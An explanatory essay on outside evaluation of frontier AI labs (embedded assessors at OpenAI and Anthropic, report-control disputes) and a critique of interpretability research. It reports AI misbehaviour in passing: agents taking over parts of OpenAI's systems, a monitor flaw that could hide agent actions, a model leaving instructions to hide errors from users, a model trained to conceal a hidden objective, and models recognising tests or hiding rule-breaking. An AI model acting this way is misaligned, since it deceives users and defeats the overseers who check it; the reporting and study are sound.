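Some readers of the report were angry about the investigation's terms. One said the team was far too small, and asked why nobody was investigating the other occasions when agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's own systems. Another refused to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decline to invite METR next time. This reader praised the investigators' work but blamed OpenAI for imposing strict terms and then taking credit for an outside investigation. The same reader wanted a body closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and a law to compel cooperation after serious incidents.

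The best reply is that the investigators published these limits themselves, and that OpenAI invited them back when the first data was inadequate. A company that only wanted a reassuring headline could have stopped after two days. The findings were also embarrassing for OpenAI, but they covered only one week. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general called the attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation in a lawsuit, but it concerns the question that OpenAI had kept off the investigators' list.

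### A trial of embedded assessment

METR and Redwood were also testing a different arrangement at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each had one researcher examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

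They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden many of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. On 22 October the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. Keeping the details of a security flaw private makes sense, because an attacker could use them. But METR and Redwood also couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, as they could in some earlier evaluations. That restriction is harder to defend, since a note that OpenAI had removed a paragraph wouldn't help anyone attack the system. The two groups said they expected more transparency in future.

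### What the companies promised in September

Dario Amodei made his pledge on 12 September, in an essay that called for slower AI development. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that the pledge meant giving embedded assessors access "comparable to an employee's". They could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff. They would also check whether the company kept its safety commitments.

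Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee-like access" to internal systems. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei said assessors should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

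Access of this kind would let evaluators learn what they can't from testing a finished model. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* notes that until recently the labs brought in outsiders only shortly before the public launch. By then a model might already have misbehaved in training, or while the lab's own staff were using it. John Steidley of Palisade Research gave the example of testing whether a model resists being shut down. A model could pass because it has no tendency to resist, or because the lab trained it to do well on that kind of test. Steidley said that outsiders would need the training data and logs to tell which.

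The White House accord of 29 September covered more companies but committed them to less. According to NPR, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. They promised only to have an outsider assess their companies' safety practices. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that nobody had settled who would pay these outsiders, what they could see or how they would report. A company could therefore hire an evaluator for a narrow task and say it was honouring the accord, while doing much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

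### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models to find flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

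Accenture was an awkward choice for an independent assessor, because it makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI and already had a business partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic presented the firm's commercial experience as an advantage, because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. Anthropic would also pay for the work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the company justified this by the "importance and urgency" of the work, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out how odd it was for Anthropic to say this while announcing that it would fund the evaluation itself.

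On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for embedded assessors to be "meaningfully independent". As AFP quotes it, the letter set three minimum conditions: frontier labs should not own or govern the assessor, the assessor should have no other significant business with them, and it should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

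Accenture would probably fail the condition about other business, unless its existing work with Anthropic is too small to count as significant. Nothing suggests that it fails the other two. The letter doesn't rule out every payment from a lab, so Apollo could charge its usual fee and still comply. This distinction is reasonable because an evaluator that reports something unwelcome about Anthropic risks losing its evaluation contract, and it could lose much more if it also sells services built on Anthropic's models.

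The size of Accenture's own investment may also matter. A firm that spends $1 billion on a new line of business needs customers for it, and there are only a few frontier labs. That gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with them, though it also has a reputation to protect with clients who rely on its judgment about AI.

In Anthropic's defence, no system for pooled funding existed yet. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the Accenture deal was non-exclusive and that Anthropic promised to announce more evaluators. Anthropic was also discussing embedded work with METR, which would use its own money. However, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

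Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a pooled fund. Anthropic's expected investment is at least $200 million a year, several times the contribution Koivula and Tlaie suggested for each top company in 2025. Paying some of that into a fund that chose its own assessors would show that Anthropic meant what it said about the long term.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). Geo News also reports an allegation that they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

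Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he suspected that the company had fired him for these warnings.

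Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to a letter from the three researchers. Wang said the dismissals showed everyone still at OpenAI that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

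OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes its statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

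The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job is to help METR must repeatedly decide what METR may see. That person could break a rule while trying to do the job well, or annoy a manager without breaking any rule. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would settle the question, and it generally keeps employment matters private. METR may know what Korbak told it, but it would also need to know OpenAI's rules to judge whether he broke them.

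The dismissals could make assessments worse whichever account is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His report is second-hand, and OpenAI disputed his characterisation of events. But embedded assessors depend on staff to mention problems nobody asked about, and few people will do that if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

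### The argument about who controls the reports

Meanwhile, the companies were negotiating with evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. Both had promised the opposite only a few weeks earlier. The companies worried that assessors might take trade secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the assessors work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

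Those worries are reasonable, especially for companies planning to sell shares to the public. But a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. A new training method could be very valuable to a competitor and also be the reason a model has started to hide its mistakes. If the lab redacts the method, readers may not be able to judge the assessor's conclusion.

By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened, at least with some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. However, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, it will have more control over reports from Faculty, which it pays, than over METR's. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports,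 and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether there were major redactions. Those terms are better than the ones METR and Redwood had accepted for their summer trial.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The announcement, which thezvi quotes at length, describes a different job for each. Apollo will look for subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help OpenAI understand and correct its models during training.

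| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Six people for four months | A first phase; the scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | A continuing collaboration |
| Scope | Four claims about subversion | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
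| Access | Selected models, copies saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Saved copies of the model, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | Internals of OpenAI's models, studied with Goodfire's own platform |
| Interviews | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Apparently none | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Apparently none |
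| Redaction and publication | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI's standard practice is to redact confidential information | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

The interview entries for METR and Goodfire are based on a remark by Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed "to really be allowed to talk to employees". In its outline, OpenAI mentions conversations with researchers only for Apollo and Transluce.

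Apollo's scope is narrow, but it covers questions that no outsider could answer by testing a released model. Apollo will check four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Subversion is a practical concern. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that, by OpenAI's own account, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

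Apollo also has the most detailed rules about what it can say. If, for example, an approved engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can look for independent evidence, such as a log, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from having a casual remark published as fact, which is fair, since engineers are sometimes wrong about what happened on another team. But readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, not whether it was trivial or alarming.

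The rules are stricter for staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved. If one of them approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so these employees can't use Apollo to report something discreetly. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the approved list. After the dismissal of the three researchers, a list does have the advantage that the people on it know they're allowed to talk.

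### How far the terms fall short

The agreements don't provide the employee-like access that Altman promised. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She compared their position to that of an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the research teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but announcements by OpenAI and the assessors support much of its account of the terms. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is not technically feasible.

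The gap in scope seems more serious than the missing Slack account. Thezvi notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded assessor. Anthropic's September description of embedded evaluation had included that check. Without it, an assessor could spend months inside OpenAI and do excellent work on one training run without forming a view on whether the company had broken a promise in another department.

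In October, METR had published a broader proposal for assessing how badly a developer's agents might plausibly behave. According to Mother Jones, METR believes outside researchers should, where possible, see as much of the code and computing systems as an employee working on a similar problem. METR also wanted to examine internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. Nathan Calvin, who has also criticised Anthropic, called the METR arrangement extremely narrow. As in the summer, the agreed work does not cover how often things go wrong across the company.

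All three dismissed researchers saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access.

OpenAI described the agreements differently, saying in a post quoted by ITPro that they "support our commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence". That may well be true, because the accord requires so little. But thezvi observes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and worries that the accord may have replaced it. The safety-washing charge is strongest here, because someone who remembers the promise of employee-like access and hears that four respected groups are working inside OpenAI could easily assume that the company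 has kept it.

Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access, and said that a truly independent assessment would need the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. It also insisted on the right to explain its terms and their limits in public, so critics could list the restrictions within a day.

### The case for a limited pilot

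Thezvi thinks people should be glad about the agreements and also say clearly that they fall short of the pledge. No law forced OpenAI to sign them, and he considers the four groups credible and their investigations valuable. Calvin complained about METR's scope but called the agreements reasonable collaborations if they lead to better ones.

The pilot is much larger than anything OpenAI had allowed before. Three people on site for six days is 18 person-days of work. Six Apollo researchers working full time for four months would put in roughly 500, and Apollo is only one of the four groups. The assessors will also have more time to read the evidence themselves, so they should rely less on AI summaries like those that misled the Hugging Face team.

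There is a practical argument for limiting assessors' access at first. Both companies acknowledge that embedded assessment has no agreed standards, and a lab that gave outsiders complete access on the first day could easily have a leak that ended the experiment. In its statement to NPR, OpenAI said it expected to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learned. Banks also limit a new auditor's access, but unlike the labs, they can't choose which of their accounts the auditor may examine.

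The weakness of this argument is that it could justify almost any terms for as long as the company likes. OpenAI had worked with METR and Apollo for years, and with METR inside its offices that summer, so it knew these groups fairly well by November. The plans for 2027 give a better idea of whether it will go further. Transluce expects its follow-on assessment to include access to more models and information about how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI and METR have discussed a broader review of monitoring, but it still depends on them agreeing on its scope.

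## The charge against interpretability research

When an evaluator's name appears in a system card, readers learn that an outsider tested the model. Few people would mistake interpretability research for outside approval of a release, because much of it concerns models older or smaller than the one on sale, and the labs' own staff do a large share of it. If this research makes a lab look safer than it is, it probably does so by giving people the impression that scientists understand the models, or soon will.

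In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) wrote that part of safety research seemed to be there to legitimise the big labs' work on more capable models, though he added that this wasn't entirely specific to interpretability. He also argued that researchers overrate their results, that the methods can help labs build stronger models, and that too many newcomers choose the field. Any of these three complaints could hold without the others, and the first two even seem to conflict, since a method that explains nothing is unlikely to improve anything.

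### The claim that the black box was open

The clearest case of somebody using interpretability as reassurance comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, not a lab. In a 2023 briefing to the US president, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, the firm said that advocates of safety guidelines often called AI models black boxes, but that recent advances had "resolved this issue". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, reports that Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, publicly rejected the claim. It also reports that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told a US Senate forum the same thing, later admitted that it wasn't true. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread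 it. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has corrected the record with either government.

Stephen Casper, himself an interpretability researcher, argued in *EIS XIII* (2024) that Anthropic deserves some of the blame. He complained that the company and its staff greeted each new paper as a breakthrough, and that this seemed to have led to the claim in the policy memo. A commenter replied that Andreessen Horowitz had simply told governments something false, and that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much remained unsolved. Casper called this basically fair. He still thought researchers could write more defensively, but acknowledged that this was an annoying thing to ask.

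The commenter has the stronger argument. The firm wanted light regulation and evidently didn't check its facts with anyone who worked on the problem, so a few more caveats in Anthropic's papers would probably have changed nothing. But the episode shows that the legitimacy effect can happen, since someone cited interpretability to two governments as a reason to worry less.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

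Casper was reviewing a paper on sparse autoencoders, then the most celebrated tool in the field. They address a problem with activations, the lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so researchers learn little from reading the numbers one by one.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the list. It takes the activations x and produces a much longer list f, whose entries are called features, then tries to rebuild the original from it:

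f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, for switching features on, so the network learns to describe each piece of text with only a few. Researchers then name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

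In May 2024 Anthropic reported that it had done this for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, with up to about 34 million features. One of them responds to text about an advanced AI causing harm or escaping control. Given a story about a machine rebellion, the autoencoder would produce a high number for that feature, positive numbers for a few others, perhaps concerning robots or war, and zeros for nearly all the rest. Researchers can also set a feature's value by hand and see how the model's behavior changes. When they turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

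A commenter on Casper's post tested the idea of a safety monitor that watches dangerous features and raises an alarm by looking at passages that had activated the AI-risk feature only weakly. One passage was about machines with orders to "Destroy all technology other than their own", and an alarm triggered only by strong activation would have missed it. The commenter admitted to hand-picking this example, but a monitor for rare and dangerous behaviour has to catch such cases.

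Segerie has a more basic objection to looking for dangerous features. If a researcher finds a feature that responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous or may just be good at recognising guns. He thinks danger comes from high-level abilities, such as hacking, which can be built from parts that all look harmless. Autoencoders and similar tools can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so a sensible-looking feature isn't proof that the tool has found something real.

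### Whether Anthropic oversold the results

Sixteen days before publishing his review, Casper made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on autoencoders would achieve. He judged that the paper fulfilled three. It found features relevant to safety and showed that they might be useful for some tasks, but it didn't find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could. Casper wrote that he was starting to wonder whether safety-washing explained the team's agenda better than practical safety work did.

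His own scoring is weak support for that suspicion. He gave the paper 1 − p points for each prediction it fulfilled and −p for each it didn't, where p was the probability he had assigned. Adding these up gives

score = number fulfilled − sum of the probabilities

The score was −0.74 and three predictions were fulfilled, so the probabilities added up to 3.74. Casper had therefore expected between three and four successes, and chance could easily explain such a small shortfall.

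Casper is more persuasive about what the paper left out. Engineers already had several ways to change a model's behaviour, and the paper barely compared autoencoders with any of them. The researchers also chose their demonstrations after seeing which features they had found, instead of fixing a list of tasks in advance. Casper said the paper omitted earlier research on illusions in interpretability, and that Anthropic didn't take part in the peer review that normally catches such omissions.

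Others defended the choice of experiment. They argued that before this paper nobody knew whether autoencoders would work on a large commercial model, and that outside researchers lacked the model and the computing power to find out but could do many of the missing comparisons later. Another commenter thought the work was useful but systematically overrated, which seemed especially bad in a field that hopes to detect subtle and dangerous failures.

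Segerie had complained about the same double standard a year earlier. In 2023, researchers found strings of text that defeated the safeguards of leading models, without explaining anything about the models' internals. He suspected that safety researchers would have been far more excited if someone had done this with interpretability.

### Autoencoders against simpler methods

Researchers published the missing comparisons in early 2025, and autoencoders did badly in most of them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests and found that autoencoders did worse than linear probes, the simple classifiers used in the Llama experiment described earlier. In March the team said it would make autoencoders a lower priority.

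*AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on two of Google's open Gemma models. One task was to detect whether a text contained a given concept. The researchers scored it by the chance that a method would rank a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The other task was to steer the model into writing about the concept while still answering fluently and following its instructions, on a scale from 0 to 2. These are the averages:

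| Method | Detecting a concept | Steering the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking a model in plain words | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference of means (average activations with the concept, minus the average without it) | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Part of the problem was choosing the right feature. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature that best matched each concept, the autoencoders' detection score rose to 0.92, though steering didn't improve. Arad and colleagues later improved steering results two- or threefold with a better way to pick features (*SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, 2025). Autoencoders can therefore be useful for both tasks, but even with better feature selection they have mostly just matched methods that need less compute.

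Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, treat DeepMind's decision as the latest in a long run of disappointments. They list earlier methods that produced appealing pictures or stories but failed closer checks. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but some of them barely changed when researchers scrambled layers of the model. Researchers also found a neuron in a language model that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried different text. DeepMind spent months tracing how its Chinchilla model did a single task, and the explanation held up less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

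Hendrycks and Hiscott think this will keep happening, because large models are complex systems like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following individual molecules. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. They argue that if a person could hold a full explanation of those weights in mind, a much smaller model could presumably have done the same job. A shorter explanation would have to drop the unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

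This is a strong argument against trying to explain a whole model, but a weaker one against studying its internals for a particular purpose. Detecting deception doesn't require explaining how the model writes poetry. The linear probes that beat DeepMind's autoencoders also use the model's activations, so that result favours probes over autoencoders as a way of studying internals. Dan Hendrycks himself recommends representation engineering, which he helped develop and which looks for patterns across many neurons at once. He mainly objects to trying to explain models from their smallest parts up.

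Simple methods also require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, as when they build a probe for harmful intent. An autoencoder sorts the activations without being told what to find, so it might turn up something nobody had thought of. Comparisons that start with a list of known concepts don't test that advantage.

### A model with a secret aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked people who didn't know the objective to find it.

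The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers wrote fictitious documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. They trained a version of Claude on these documents, then trained it further to exploit 47 of the biases. The model also began exploiting the other five without being trained to. This suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, not just 47 separate habits. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit any of this.

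Four teams then investigated the model. Three could examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, as most outside evaluators do, and did not find the objective.

The result is good evidence for giving investigators inside access, though only one team went without it, and that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The result is weaker evidence for interpretability. Some of the successful investigators used autoencoders, but the training data also helped greatly, because it contained documents describing the biases the model was exploiting. In a follow-up by researchers who already knew the answer, autoencoders did reveal features connected with reward models. But the simple method of having the model write the user's side of a conversation also worked, because the model had learned to conceal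 the biases only when it was playing the assistant.

A real hidden objective might also leave fewer traces in the data, because no one would have written documents explaining it and it might have developed gradually from thousands of ordinary rewards. Searching the data would then help less and a tool that reads the model's internals might help more, but this experiment can't show how much more.

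### The defence and the release record

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, cited this experiment in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), writing that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively. He mainly argued that interpretability is in a race with the models. He expected extremely powerful AI within a few years and was very concerned about deploying it without better understanding how it worked. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

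Amodei more or less said that the labs don't yet understand their models, and a reader who took him seriously should have come away worried. But his essay also supports the reassurance that the company can keep building because the tools will arrive in time. Segerie had called something like this perhaps his main problem with the field. He thought interpretability reinforces the idea that people must build dangerous AI first and make it safe afterwards, when they could decline to build it. He also argued that even a perfect explanation wouldn't remove every danger, since physicists understand nuclear weapons very well and the weapons are still dangerous.

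Nanda is more modest than Amodei about what the tools can do. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that neither interpretability nor any other known method is likely to show with high confidence that an advanced model isn't deceiving people. He wants interpretability to be one imperfect safeguard among several. Later that year he and his colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which said their team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and would instead choose problems that matter for safety, use the simplest method that works, and measure whether it had helped.

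Not everyone in the field likes this change. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers would put great effort into studying a model's internals and then compete with methods that don't require that effort, so the projects that survived would be the ones that scored well rather than the ones that taught anybody anything. The post gives the example of newer tools that describe a model's activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the description, and the tool may invent thoughts that the model never had. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, is closer to Nanda's position. It acknowledges mounting concern that much of the field's work has had little practical impact, and proposes judging that work by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability research.

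Release decisions are an obvious place to look for such an effect. Anthropic has begun to use interpretability in its system cards. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers found internal signs that the model recognised some tests as artificial. When they suppressed those signals and reran the tests, the model behaved worse in some of them. Anthropic still concluded that it behaved better than earlier models. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, researchers examined a few episodes in which early versions had broken rules and hidden the evidence. Features connected with concealment were active at the time, even where the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear.

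Both are useful, and the first directly addresses a weakness of ordinary testing. But no lab seems to have said publicly that an interpretability result delayed, limited or cancelled a release. Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos Preview, but because of its ability to hack. With Sonnet 4.5, the result made the evidence for release look more thorough, and Anthropic released the model. That may have been the right decision, but it is also what a critic would expect.

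OpenAI did withdraw an update in April 2025 that had made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive actions, but interpretability played no part in that decision. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the interpretability company Goodfire points out that OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, which came to light only when users reported it. Goodfire takes this as a reason to look inside models. That is a fair argument, although no interpretability researcher had caught the problem either.

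### Whether the methods make models more capable

Segerie's clearest example of spillover is the induction head, a mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern it has seen before. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and the model reaches "Mary" again, the mechanism helps it predict "Smith". Researchers at Anthropic described it in detail while trying to understand how models work. Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, then used small tests based on this ability to see why a faster kind of network was worse at language. They designed a new component that could pass the tests, and a small model that combined it with the usual one predicted text slightly better than a standard model of the same size.

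His other example, the logit lens, is less clear. This technique shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation. Engineers have used a very similar method to make models answer faster, but Segerie notes that their paper doesn't cite the logit lens, so they may well have had the idea independently.

These cases help reconcile the charge that interpretability is useless with the charge that it is dangerous. Segerie thinks a little understanding helps capabilities work more than safety work, because an engineer can easily measure whether a change made a model faster or more accurate. Nobody has an equally easy way to measure safety. A rough account of one mechanism could therefore inspire a better component long before anyone could use it to rule out deception.

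Labs improve models mainly by using more computing power, better data and huge numbers of experiments. Two examples from several years of published research are weak evidence that interpretability has contributed much, though that could change if the field succeeds. Nate Soares has urged researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities. This advice makes sense as a way to avoid advancing capabilities, but it conflicts with Casper's complaint, because outsiders can't check a private result for exaggeration.

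Interpretability can also help labs sell the models they already have. Amodei explained that businesses avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because no one can put firm limits on its mistakes. In mortgage lending, the law may require a lender to explain its decisions. Better interpretability could open these markets without making a model more capable. This could be a benefit or a harm, depending on the quality of the explanations. A bank that could see why a model refused a loan would treat its customers better, but a plausible false explanation would satisfy the legal requirement without helping them.

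### The pull on young researchers

The evidence on talent is mostly from 2023. Segerie reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at that year's ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety, were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research drew about three times as many participants as its other events. One of ARENA's organisers replied under Segerie's post that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, not to settle anyone's career. The organiser added that students had chosen interpretability partly because they had spent so much time around people who did it.

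Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the established conferences and reinvent existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained the field's appeal in a 2024 paper, writing that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." Hendrycks attributes the surge of interest to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, Anthropic influenced outsiders' choice of safety research without funding most of it.

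Richard Ngo, a researcher, objected strongly to Segerie's post but agreed that too many junior people were probably choosing interpretability. Segerie had asked how each line of work would reduce risk. Ngo thought this was the wrong way to judge basic science, since Galileo couldn't have listed the practical uses of astronomy. Segerie answered that this defence would justify any research. A Google DeepMind researcher gave a more specific defence, describing the work as a bet on creating new tools that other safety techniques could use.

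Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the people most opposed to frontier AI, want both a treaty to stop its development and more interpretability research. They once told a large foundation that it should spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way, and they say they would give the same advice today. They guess that in early 2025 the field had about 0.1% as many people as the effort to make AI more capable, and 0.01% as much money. They also think interpretability is at best a fiftieth of the way to where it would need to be.

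Yudkowsky praised a 2024 demonstration by Transluce, now one of OpenAI's assessors. Transluce asked a small model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11. The researchers looked at what was active inside the model and found associations with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those associations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky added that a programmer could have found the same kind of mistake in a five-line program without any research.

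Segerie's recommended alternative has also become less certain to work. He expected the first dangerous models to reason mainly in readable English, which people could monitor without studying the models' internals. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed the design of its models so that they can think more before producing each word of their written reasoning. The change seems to make the models more capable, but they may also write down less of their thinking. If that continues, researchers will have more reason to study their internals.

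In a later review of his post, Segerie said that some of its claims were now incorrect and that interpretability looked more feasible than he had thought, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering. The poor results for sparse autoencoders weaken the first reason. He stands by the post's view of what the field should prioritize.

### Goodfire's two kinds of customer

Goodfire's interpretability work is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means it is committed to a social purpose as well as profit, and it describes safety as fundamental to its mission. It also says it wants AI to be "understood, debugged, and shaped like software". SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) describes a platform that lets customers find knowledge hidden in a model, shape its behaviour and "improve its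 performance". In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The press release said the money was for designing models with interpretability.

Alfour's description of Goodfire as a business that uses interpretability for capabilities is therefore partly right, but it leaves things out, as the commenter who called it unfair said. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026) shows why safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. The researchers used probes to find statements that a model was probably making up, then trained the model to correct them. The resulting model was 58% less likely to invent facts and did about as well as before on standard tests. A model that invents less is safer for someone asking about medicines, but it is also a better product,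 and Goodfire's customers would pay for it for that reason alone.

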